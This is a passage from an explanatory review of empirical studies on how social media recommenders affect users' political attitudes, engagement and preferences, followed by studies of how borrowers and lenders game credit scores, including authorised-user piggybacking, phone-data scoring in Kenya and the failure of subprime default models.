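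Gauthier and colleagues then paid everyone to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random. This created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed had to switch it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the sample differ from one another. For political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative view.

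| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

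Everything in the "switched on" column except the last row is statistically significant, and nothing in the "switched off" column is. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. In the raw answers, 25.2% of the people who switched the algorithm on called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

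If removing the algorithm reversed its effect, the overall attitude index would have fallen by about 0.12 in the second experiment. The estimate was +0.02, with a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the data rule out a reversal of that size.

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5%) and of conservative posts (17.1%, against 14.6%). The share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both feeds, at about twice the conservative share. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

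The results in the table have at least three possible explanations, and only one requires a ranker that learned to change people's minds. A ranker built on X's 2023 formula would favour activists over newspapers if activists' posts get more reactions, and some readers could then adopt the activists' views. Alternatively, the company might have favoured conservative posts for reasons of its own. Or the ranker might have learned to manipulate users because those who had moved to the right used X more, and training rewarded that. Engagement did rise among people who switched the algorithm on, but a feed full of popular posts would raise engagement even among people whose opinions never changed.

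The accounts people followed are a closer measure of what they wanted from X. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues also compared the two groups' chronological feeds, which applied the same rule to everyone. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had used the algorithm, an increase of about 60%. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

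Like Google's users after the treatment ended, these people now made different choices because of what they had seen. Some may have developed a taste for conservative commentary, while others may have already had it and only just discovered whom to follow.

### Why Meta's studies found no effect

Academics working with Meta had already run a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, moving consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, reports that the switch substantially reduced the time they spent on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

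Two companion experiments, one that reduced content from like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts, didn't change attitudes either (*Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with one of the researchers). Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the results showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

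Gauthier and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings with their own. Everyone in the Meta experiment had already been using the algorithmic feed. If the algorithm had led them to follow certain accounts, those accounts would still appear in the chronological feed and could still influence them. Switching the algorithm off would then reveal very little about the effect of switching it on. The X data fit this explanation, since people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

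The explanation also fits experiments in which people stopped using Facebook and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced reported support for Trump, though the result didn't meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The asymmetry has other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed may be different, for instance more independent-minded or more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Opinions may also last without followed accounts reinforcing them. Someone who became convinced by a post in 2021 that crime was out of control may still believe it after the posts stop. The mechanism may also be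 weaker on Facebook than on X, because Facebook's networks consist largely of friends and relatives, whom people seldom discover through an algorithm.

Dislike of the other party needs no reconciling, because neither the Meta experiment nor the X experiment moved it.

The asymmetry makes holdouts less useful for detecting preference shifts. A company that takes long-standing users off its recommender learns how they behave without it, which may be very different from how they would behave if they had never used it. Randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join would avoid this problem. The 1,206 chronological-feed users in Gauthier and colleagues' study are only a rough substitute, because many had probably used the default feed at some point.

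### Moving hostile posts up and down

A browser extension gives researchers finer control than a choice between two tabs. It can intercept a feed on its way to the screen, send the posts to a server for scoring, and display them in a new order. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on 1,256 X users for ten days in the run-up to the 2024 US election. (*Science* published the final version in 2025.)

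The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, a language model picked out political posts that expressed several forms of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one treatment group, which cut exposure by 91%, and inserted extra ones for another, which raised exposure by 23%. Each treatment group had its own control group.

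Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are only just statistically significant, but they are about the same size in opposite directions, which makes a chance result less likely. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but these differences had faded by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

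The experiment also bears on whether a ranker would gain from making people hostile. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and the hostile posts got no more engagement than milder political ones. At face value, this means that a ranker optimized for engagement would gain little from stirring up hostility in particular. However, the experiment could have missed a gain that a platform would consider large. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, about double the control group's 0.52%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

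*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger experiment, which tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X from September 2024 to February 2025. Three rankers came from a competition among researchers. One added posts from 95 reputable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and the third used posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties. The organisers chose the other two rankers. Both moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved down insults and outrage.

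Averaged over all five rankers, an index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The news ranker and the one that moved insults down had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042, and only these two were individually significant. The researchers had specified ten outcomes in advance, and the polarisation result narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. It is more convincing alongside Piccardi's result than on its own.

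The effects on time spent are more useful for testing claims about optimisation. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) more on X. If each platform's ranker had been maximising time spent, any interference should have reduced it, as it did on Facebook. On X, time spent rose slightly under rankers that outsiders had designed for a different purpose, which should not happen if the company's own ranker was a perfect optimiser.

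This result doesn't fit the claim that X extracts as much of people's attention as it can. Its ranker may have been optimising something other than time spent, since time is only one part of its published formula, or it may not have been very good at maximising time. However, the measurement covers only desktop use, and some participants could have made up the difference on their phones.

The five rankers changed participants' feelings by applying fixed rules and classifiers, and none received a reward when those feelings changed. Only the researchers intended to change attitudes, so the shift did not involve manipulation by the rankers.

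The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, attributes the difference from Meta's null results to the choice of algorithms, since showing people more posts from the other side is different from showing them posts that both sides like. This may well be right, and it's compatible with Gauthier's explanation, because a ranker that inserts new material doesn't limit users to the accounts they already follow.

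### What users say they value

These experiments changed how people felt about politics, but they don't show whether engagement is a bad proxy for what users want. Answering that requires asking the users.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement-based and chronological rankings for 806 Twitter (now X) users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

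Tweets picked by the algorithm were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24. Readers also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They still rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18.

So the proxy failed for one kind of content and did slightly better than no ranking for the rest. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, and an increase of 0.06 in how much they valued the tweets is a small gain for that extra time. Still, the strongest claims about proxy gaming would lead one to expect a decrease. Milli's comparison also covers only two levels of optimisation, none and whatever Twitter was using that month. It can't show whether optimising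 harder for engagement would have raised or lowered what users thought of their feeds, which is mainly what the alignment claim is about.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Using people's stated preferences therefore reduced anger and partisanship but may have worsened readers' isolation from opposing views, although so small a pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents.

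People's stated preferences can also differ from what is good for them, as the Netflix commenter with the unwatched documentaries pointed out. So can a measure that sounds benign, such as reduced polarisation. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge who got less polarising feeds also reported a worse experience on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed 664 people for six weeks, using a browser extension to hide posts and comments that a widely used classifier scored as toxic. Hiding them raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points, the opposite of what one would expect. Hiding the same amount of non-toxic content at random had no such effect,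 so a shorter feed alone doesn't explain the result.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier because toxic posts often come from friends or political allies and show what they are arguing about. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from big accounts, which supports this explanation. The sample is small and the finding needs repeating. If the finding holds, a platform that measured user welfare by low toxicity instead of engagement would still be using a flawed proxy, and a ranker that optimised harder for it would make people worse off.

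### Slanted videos and scripted viewers

For years, critics accused YouTube's recommender of leading people from ordinary political videos to extreme ones, and of making their opinions more extreme as a result. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people.

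The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose each of the next four from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, two of the recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For others, three agreed and one disagreed. Liberals shown the three-to-one split chose liberal videos about 6 percentage points more often than those shown the even split, and conservatives chose them about 12 points less often.

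Participants' policy attitudes hardly changed. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth, Liu and colleagues showed participants a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. For some participants the videos became more extreme, but the experiment again found little effect.

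An average session in Liu's experiment lasted 23 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing. They are evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations routinely radicalise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users became markedly more partisan within 30 recommendations, while Liu's real viewers showed no comparable shift after four. The comparison is loose, because the simulation polarised users by showing them the other side's material, while Liu's slanted feed showed viewers more from the side they were already watching.

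Slanted recommendations didn't reliably keep people watching longer. In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with slanted recommendations. A ranker trained on these people to maximize watch time would sometimes have learned to balance its recommendations.

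The first claim, about what YouTube recommends, is harder to test than it looks. One approach is to use bots. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, for example, used 360 bots with new accounts, sorted them into six political groups from far left to far right, and recorded what YouTube recommended after each video. A bot like this shows how the recommender treats a given viewing history. It has no tastes or opinions of its own, so it can't show what a person with that history would have watched without the recommendations, or whether the recommendations would have changed that person's views.

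Other studies use real people's browsing records. They have found that, on average, viewing of radical YouTube channels doesn't rise over time or during a long session, and that people who watch these channels also tend to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. The records show what people clicked on but not the recommendations they ignored.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and picked 125 people, most of whom watched some far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules, such as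 always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos practically disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether it had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The home page took longer to change.

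The second experiment is useful evidence about feedback loops. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, feeds soon narrowed to about five items. But YouTube's sidebar recommendations, at least after the company changed its algorithm in 2019, quickly stopped reflecting a viewer's history once the viewer started to behave differently. Because the experiment used bots, it can't show whether a real person whose feed had been full of far-right videos would start to behave differently.

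Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. Their method measures preference as a difference:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

Suppose a person's videos average 0.12 on the partisan scale and the bot's average 0.05. The method attributes the difference of 0.07 to the person. It would do the same if the person's videos had averaged only 0.03 when they joined YouTube and five years of recommendations had raised the average to 0.12, because it takes the person's tastes as they were in 2021 or 2022, regardless of how they formed. The method can therefore show that the recommender wasn't pulling people further towards the extremes at that time, but not that it never changed what they wanted.

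Subscriptions raise the same difficulty because recommenders may influence them. Several studies found that viewers of extreme channels usually subscribe to them or arrive from other websites, and many readers have taken this as a sign that the viewers sought the material out. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm affected whom people chose to follow. If YouTube works in a similar way, its recommender also led to some of those subscriptions.

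### Users who train their feeds

Recommenders learn from clicks on the assumption that people click on what they like. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) calls a user *strategic* if they choose their behaviour partly for its effect on later recommendations. For example, someone might scroll past a cat video they enjoy because they don't want their feed to fill with cat videos. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way gives the highest immediate payoff, while a strategic user maximises the total payoff over all the items to come, given what they believe about the algorithm.

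A strategic user's behavior should depend on what they believe about the algorithm and on whether there will be later recommendations, while a naive user's should depend on neither.

Cen and colleagues tested whether people use a music player differently depending on what they think its algorithm learns from and whether they expect recommendations from it. In the experiment, 657 people each listened for two sessions of five minutes, and the player picked every song at random. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second 6.4. Separately, the researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people used the buttons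 more, skipped more songs in the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, giving up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm.

Some of the difference may come from participants wanting to do what the instructions implied. But people told about listening time pressed the like and dislike buttons less often than people told nothing, though nobody had mentioned the buttons to either group. Participants seem to have arrived believing that likes matter and to have adjusted when they heard otherwise.

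Nearly half of the participants also said they steer their real feeds. Some ignore things they like to avoid being shown too many of them, and others keep separate accounts for different moods or browse in private mode.

These users are in a sense gaming the measure, like a borrower who pays down a card before the bank reports the balance, but they want the recommender to serve them better, which is also the goal that the proxy stands for. If people click differently depending on how they think the algorithm works, though, logs from one ranker are an unreliable guide to how they will behave under the next, even when their tastes stay the same. For example, someone might click "like" on more jazz songs because they have come to love jazz, or because they have read an article about how Spotify works.

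In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this kind of steering can succeed. In his model, users decide deliberately whether to start watching something, but how long they continue depends on impulse. Suppose celebrity gossip holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a history programme for 4, although the user gets more out of the history. A platform that maximises minutes will offer gossip as long as the user always accepts it. If the user accepts gossip with probability *f* and history every time, each offer of gossip produces an average of 10*f* minutes of viewing, and each offer of history produces 4. The user therefore has to turn down gossip more than 60% of the time before the platform gets more minutes by offering history.

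Users give something up each time they refuse gossip, because gossip is still more fun than nothing. Refusing is worthwhile only for users who give enough weight to later recommendations. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm if they look further ahead than a critical horizon, and that otherwise it steers them. Adding a button that only registers strong disinterest, and that takes an extra click, shortens this horizon considerably. The model assumes that the algorithm responds perfectly to users' strategies, which real algorithms don't do, but it shows that a long horizon can matter as much for the user as for the recommender.

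### Whether users become more predictable

None of these studies tested Russell's claim that recommenders make people easier to predict. Gauthier, Piccardi, Stray and Liu recorded attitudes and engagement. Milli's audit measured each person's feed only once, Hosseinmardi's bots had no opinions that could change, and Cen's music player did not use a learning algorithm during the sessions.

Some of the results bear on the claim indirectly, because Russell linked predictability to more extreme views. On X, the algorithm made users' opinions more conservative on average. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. Partisanship and dislike of the other party did not change. A ranker that pushed each user towards the nearer extreme should have moved Democrats to the left. There is no sign of that in the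 data, though seven weeks may have been too short for it to appear.

A recommender's predictions can become more accurate without any change in its users' tastes. If a user clicks on 90% of sports clips and 50% of cookery clips, and her feed contains equal numbers of each, the best possible guess about whether she will click is right 70% of the time. If the recommender stops showing her cookery, the best guess is right 90% of the time. A company that saw its forecasts improve in this way might conclude that it was making people more predictable, when it had only removed the clips that were harder to predict. To measure predictability directly, researchers would have to offer the same items to people who had spent months on different rankers and compare how well a model predicted each group's choices. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions by people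 on randomly assigned rankers, but each group kept seeing a different feed, so these records would need further work before they could show whether the rankers had made people more predictable.

Even if predictability had risen, experiments with browser extensions would be poorly suited to explaining why. The extensions reorder posts after the platform has ranked them, while the platform's model keeps training on everyone's data, in which a few thousand participants make almost no difference. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could therefore measure how people respond to a new feed, but not how a ranker retrained on those responses would change the feed. It also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, or show what journalists and politicians would start to post if a whole platform changed its ranking.

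Outside researchers have tried to infer what a ranker is optimising from what it shows. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that bots on TikTok received more Republican than Democratic material. The researchers calculated what the bots would have received if recommendations had depended only on public counts, such as a video's plays, likes and shares or a channel's followers. A gap between the two would suggest that something other than popularity affected the recommendations. But a ranker like TikTok's can also use predictions of how each viewer will react, which the public counts don't include. The same gap could therefore come from a political preference at the company or from accurate predictions about viewers.

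## How borrowers and lenders game credit scores

Credit scores are easier to check than TikTok's ranker because everyone knows they are supposed to predict default. Lenders record defaults, so researchers can see whether a score still predicts them after people have had time to adapt to it. Good evidence shows that scores become less reliable when borrowers and lenders gain from working around them. This evidence is much weaker support for the claim that a trained model would exploit a flaw in its own objective, because in these cases people exploited the scores.

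### What a borrower will pay to pass

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. A scorer publishes a rule, people change their records at some cost to themselves, and the scorer applies the rule to the changed records. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, set out the standard model and criticise it. In that model, a person with record *x* chooses the new record *x*′ that maximises

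*v* × *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f* is 1 if the lender approves the person and 0 if it doesn't, *v* is what approval is worth to the person, and *c* is the cost of changing the record.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 620, approval is worth $300 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $10. Applicants who start between 590 and 620 will buy just enough points to reach 620, and those below 590 will buy none. If the extra points come from tricks that don't affect repayment, the lender is now approving people whose default risk matches a score as low as 590. It could raise the cutoff to 650 to keep them out, but then a creditworthy borrower with a score of 630, who already qualified under the old cutoff, would have to spend $200 on extra points. Researchers call this cost to creditworthy people the *social burden*. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that,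 within a broad class of models of how people respond, the standard model leads a lender that believes it to choose a rule with the highest social burden.

The standard model also predicts that nobody will score just below the cutoff and many people will score exactly on it. Data from 2003 on FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, show no such pattern. Lenders commonly required 620 for their better rates, yet the distribution of scores was smooth around that number. People may still have gamed their scores, but they evidently couldn't hit an exact score, and differences between lenders' cutoffs would also have blurred the pattern. Jagadeesan and colleagues prefer a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong target. A lender using that model would set a less extreme cutoff than one using the standard model.

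Gaming doesn't always make a score less accurate. If everyone can add 20 points to their score, the lender can raise its cutoff by 20 and approve the same people as before. Gaming can make a score less accurate when some people can do it more easily than others, because a high score may then belong to a safe borrower or to someone good at gaming the score. If the people who are good at gaming are also the better risks, gaming can even improve predictions, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) show in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

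### Car colour and safety features

A person can also raise a score by becoming a lower risk. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer that sets premiums using a car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which are correlated with claims. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of a claim, while choosing a colour correlated with fewer claims lowers only the premium.

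The insurer could prevent this kind of gaming by using only information about things that cause claims, so that drivers could lower their premiums only by changing those things. But a lender that did the same would lose a lot of useful information, since credit scores rely heavily on signs of good borrowing habits that don't themselves make anyone repay. The age of a person's oldest account is probably one of these. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of goal the people being scored might have, a scorer does at least as well if it also uses certain other information that people can't tamper with. However, the scorer has to know which information that is.

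Some changes in behavior are real but temporary. Kühne and colleagues cite a study of car insurers that temporarily monitor customers' driving to set a price. Customers drove differently while monitored, which made the insurers' predictions worse. A borrower who stays out of debt only until a mortgage comes through would make a lender's predictions worse in the same way.

### Renting an old account

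Borrowers can't backdate a new credit card, but Americans found a way to buy the appearance of an older account through a rule intended to help married women.

A credit card holder can name someone else as an *authorised user*, who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. In the 1970s, women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported couples' shared accounts under the husband's name alone. Since 1975, a Federal Reserve rule has therefore required lenders to report accounts on which a customer's spouse is an authorised user, and to consider the history of those accounts when the spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without recording which were spouses, so score makers couldn't distinguish spouses from other users. A new user's credit record showed the account's whole history, including the years before they joined it.

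In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as *piggybacking*. Buyers paid between $1,000 and $2,000, and account owners could earn about $200 a month. Buyers received neither a card nor the account number, so the purchase changed only their credit records.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much this could raise a score. They used 232,467 credit records from 2003 and a scoring model that the Federal Reserve, where they worked, had built to imitate commercial ones. To each record they added a nearly ideal account, opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. The average score rose by 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 35 points on the FICO scale.

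Lenders sort borrowers into segments, from subprime (the riskiest) through near-prime and prime to super-prime. The extra account from piggybacking moved 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher segment. It had the largest effect on borrowers with little credit history. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old gained an average of 22.4 points, equivalent to roughly 110 FICO points. It helped people with a bad record much less. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments moved up a segment.

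These estimates are close to an upper limit, because few accounts for rent would have been as good as the simulated one. Avery and colleagues also couldn't tell how many people had paid for piggybacking, or whether they defaulted more often than their new scores implied. In the terms used earlier for learners, the study shows that borrowers had an incentive to game the score, and the companies' existence shows that some pursued it. The study doesn't measure how much less accurate the scores became. A 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch found authorised-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages, but over a third of all borrowers with a score had at least one such account, mostly for ordinary reasons.

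Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight, while VantageScore, a competing score, excluded them. Excluding them discards useful information, because genuine authorised users often share money with the account holder. Avery and colleagues measured the effect using the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the shares of good and bad borrowers whom a score would accept. When they rebuilt their model without these accounts, the gap for borrowers as a whole fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points. The accounts were more informative for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, for whom piggybacking was also most effective. For this group, the gap fell from 42.7 to 40.2 points.

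### Paid to look rich

In Kenya and many other countries, lenders also score people with little or no credit history by how they use their phones. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind in 2018. Björkegren and colleagues report that gaming became common as these systems grew and borrowers learned what raised their limits. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. It's hard to say whether that is gaming, since the savings may also help them repay.

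To study gaming directly, Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to traits it predicted from their phone use. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if the app guessed that the user was a high earner. Others rewarded people for appearing intelligent or for high phone activity. The app hid the payment rule in some challenges and disclosed it in others, along with a calculator that showed what each change in behaviour would earn.

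Before that, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour by paying randomly chosen participants for actions such as sending a text. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per call to someone outside their contacts led to only about one more such call at weekends. People also differed in their ability to game, and such differences make a score less accurate. Someone at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

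The researchers used these measurements to build a rule that allows for gaming. Suppose a person naturally sends *x*₀ texts, the rule pays *β* for each one, and moving away from *x*₀ costs ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)². The person does best by sending

*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*

An ordinary method chooses the *β* that predicts best from *x*₀, people's behaviour when nobody is paying them to change it. The *strategy-robust* method instead chooses the *β* that predicts best from *x*₀ + *β*/*c*, their behaviour once the rule is in use. It therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change, especially if some people can change them much more easily than others.

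The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners called more and texted less. Given the estimated costs, a typical person would make about one more call a week and send 11 fewer texts in response. The robust rule still paid 0.542 cents per call but deducted only 0.107 cents per text.

The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over income, intelligence and phone activity. The payments themselves averaged about $3.

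| Rule | Hidden from users | Disclosed to users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 8% larger than the hidden ordinary rule's, which is the relevant comparison for a lender that now relies on secrecy. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the paper, puts this difference at 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

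People's responses were very noisy, and none of the following changes was clearly different from zero. Users who saw the rule for income made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged, but they also received about 12 fewer texts, even though the rule paid a little for receiving more. Users who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule encouraged.

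Accuracy may have fallen by so much, even though average behaviour hardly changed, because a few people gamed the rule heavily while most ignored it. The results on disclosed rules also come from fairly small samples, with 252 weekly observations for the ordinary rule and 216 for the robust one.

The app's weak predictions are a bigger reason for caution. Even before anyone gamed it, the app was bad at guessing most of these traits. Simple rules like the ones it used explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, though they did much better on phone activity. A lender would have no use for a credit score that weak. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people game scores based on phone data than it is of how much accuracy a real lender would lose to gaming.

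Lenders usually keep their rules secret and retrain their models when the predictions get worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach in an example they designed to be hard for it. The ordinary rule took over a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule when they refitted it on all the behaviour seen so far. When they used only the latest round, it swung back and forth without settling, like the traffic forecasts described earlier.

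### Lenders who stopped asking

A score can also fail because lenders change their behaviour, even if no borrower has gamed it. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied American subprime mortgages made from 1997 to 2006. The share of these loans that lenders sold to investors (*securitisation*) rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

A mortgage lender can use hard information, which it can document for others, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. It can also collect soft information, for example by learning in an interview that an applicant's job is at risk, or by noticing that somebody has inflated the value of the house. Collecting soft information takes time and money, but it lets a lender that keeps the loan avoid losses. If the lender sells the loan, investors can't verify what the loan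 officer noticed, so they pay a price based only on the hard information, and the lender has little reason to collect the soft information.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default. A lender that interviews everyone identifies and rejects 15 of those 20 and lends to the other 85, so 5 of the 85 borrowers default, or about 6%. If the lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100, 20% default. A model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 6%, because the applicants' scores are the same.

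The records fit this account. In 1997, borrowers' credit scores and the relative size of their loans explained about 3% of the differences in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%. Lenders had come to rely on these two variables much more, though not exclusively. Interest rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same credit score, particularly those with low scores, about whom soft information would have been most useful.

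Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default within two years, and 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, the actual default rate exceeded the prediction by 25.5 percentage points. Refitting the model on all loans up to the end of 2005 reduced that gap to 15.1 points.

Falling house prices clearly contributed to defaults on the latest of these loans. But national prices didn't drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, and the model already underpredicted defaults on loans from 2004 and before. Even when Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, about half the error remained.

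Two further checks suggest that soft information was lost. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for loans with little paperwork on income and assets, where a loan officer's own impressions would have mattered most. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to the earliest of these low-paperwork loans and tested it on those made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. Its average error was close to zero.

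The case for soft information is strong but circumstantial. The data don't show how much each lender securitised, so the study can't compare lenders that sold their loans with lenders that kept them. Over the same years, loans with little paperwork grew from about 25% of the total to 45%, which would also have given borrowers and brokers more room to lie about income.

Rajan and colleagues present the failure as an example of the *Lucas critique*. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response. If a bank with armed guards has gone 30 years without a robbery, a model fitted to its records will estimate a risk near zero, which is a poor guide to the risk after the bank dismisses the guards. The old default models were based on borrowers whom lenders had screened carefully,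 and rating agencies kept using such models after much of the screening had stopped. In November 2007, the rating agency S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no paperwork by about 60%.

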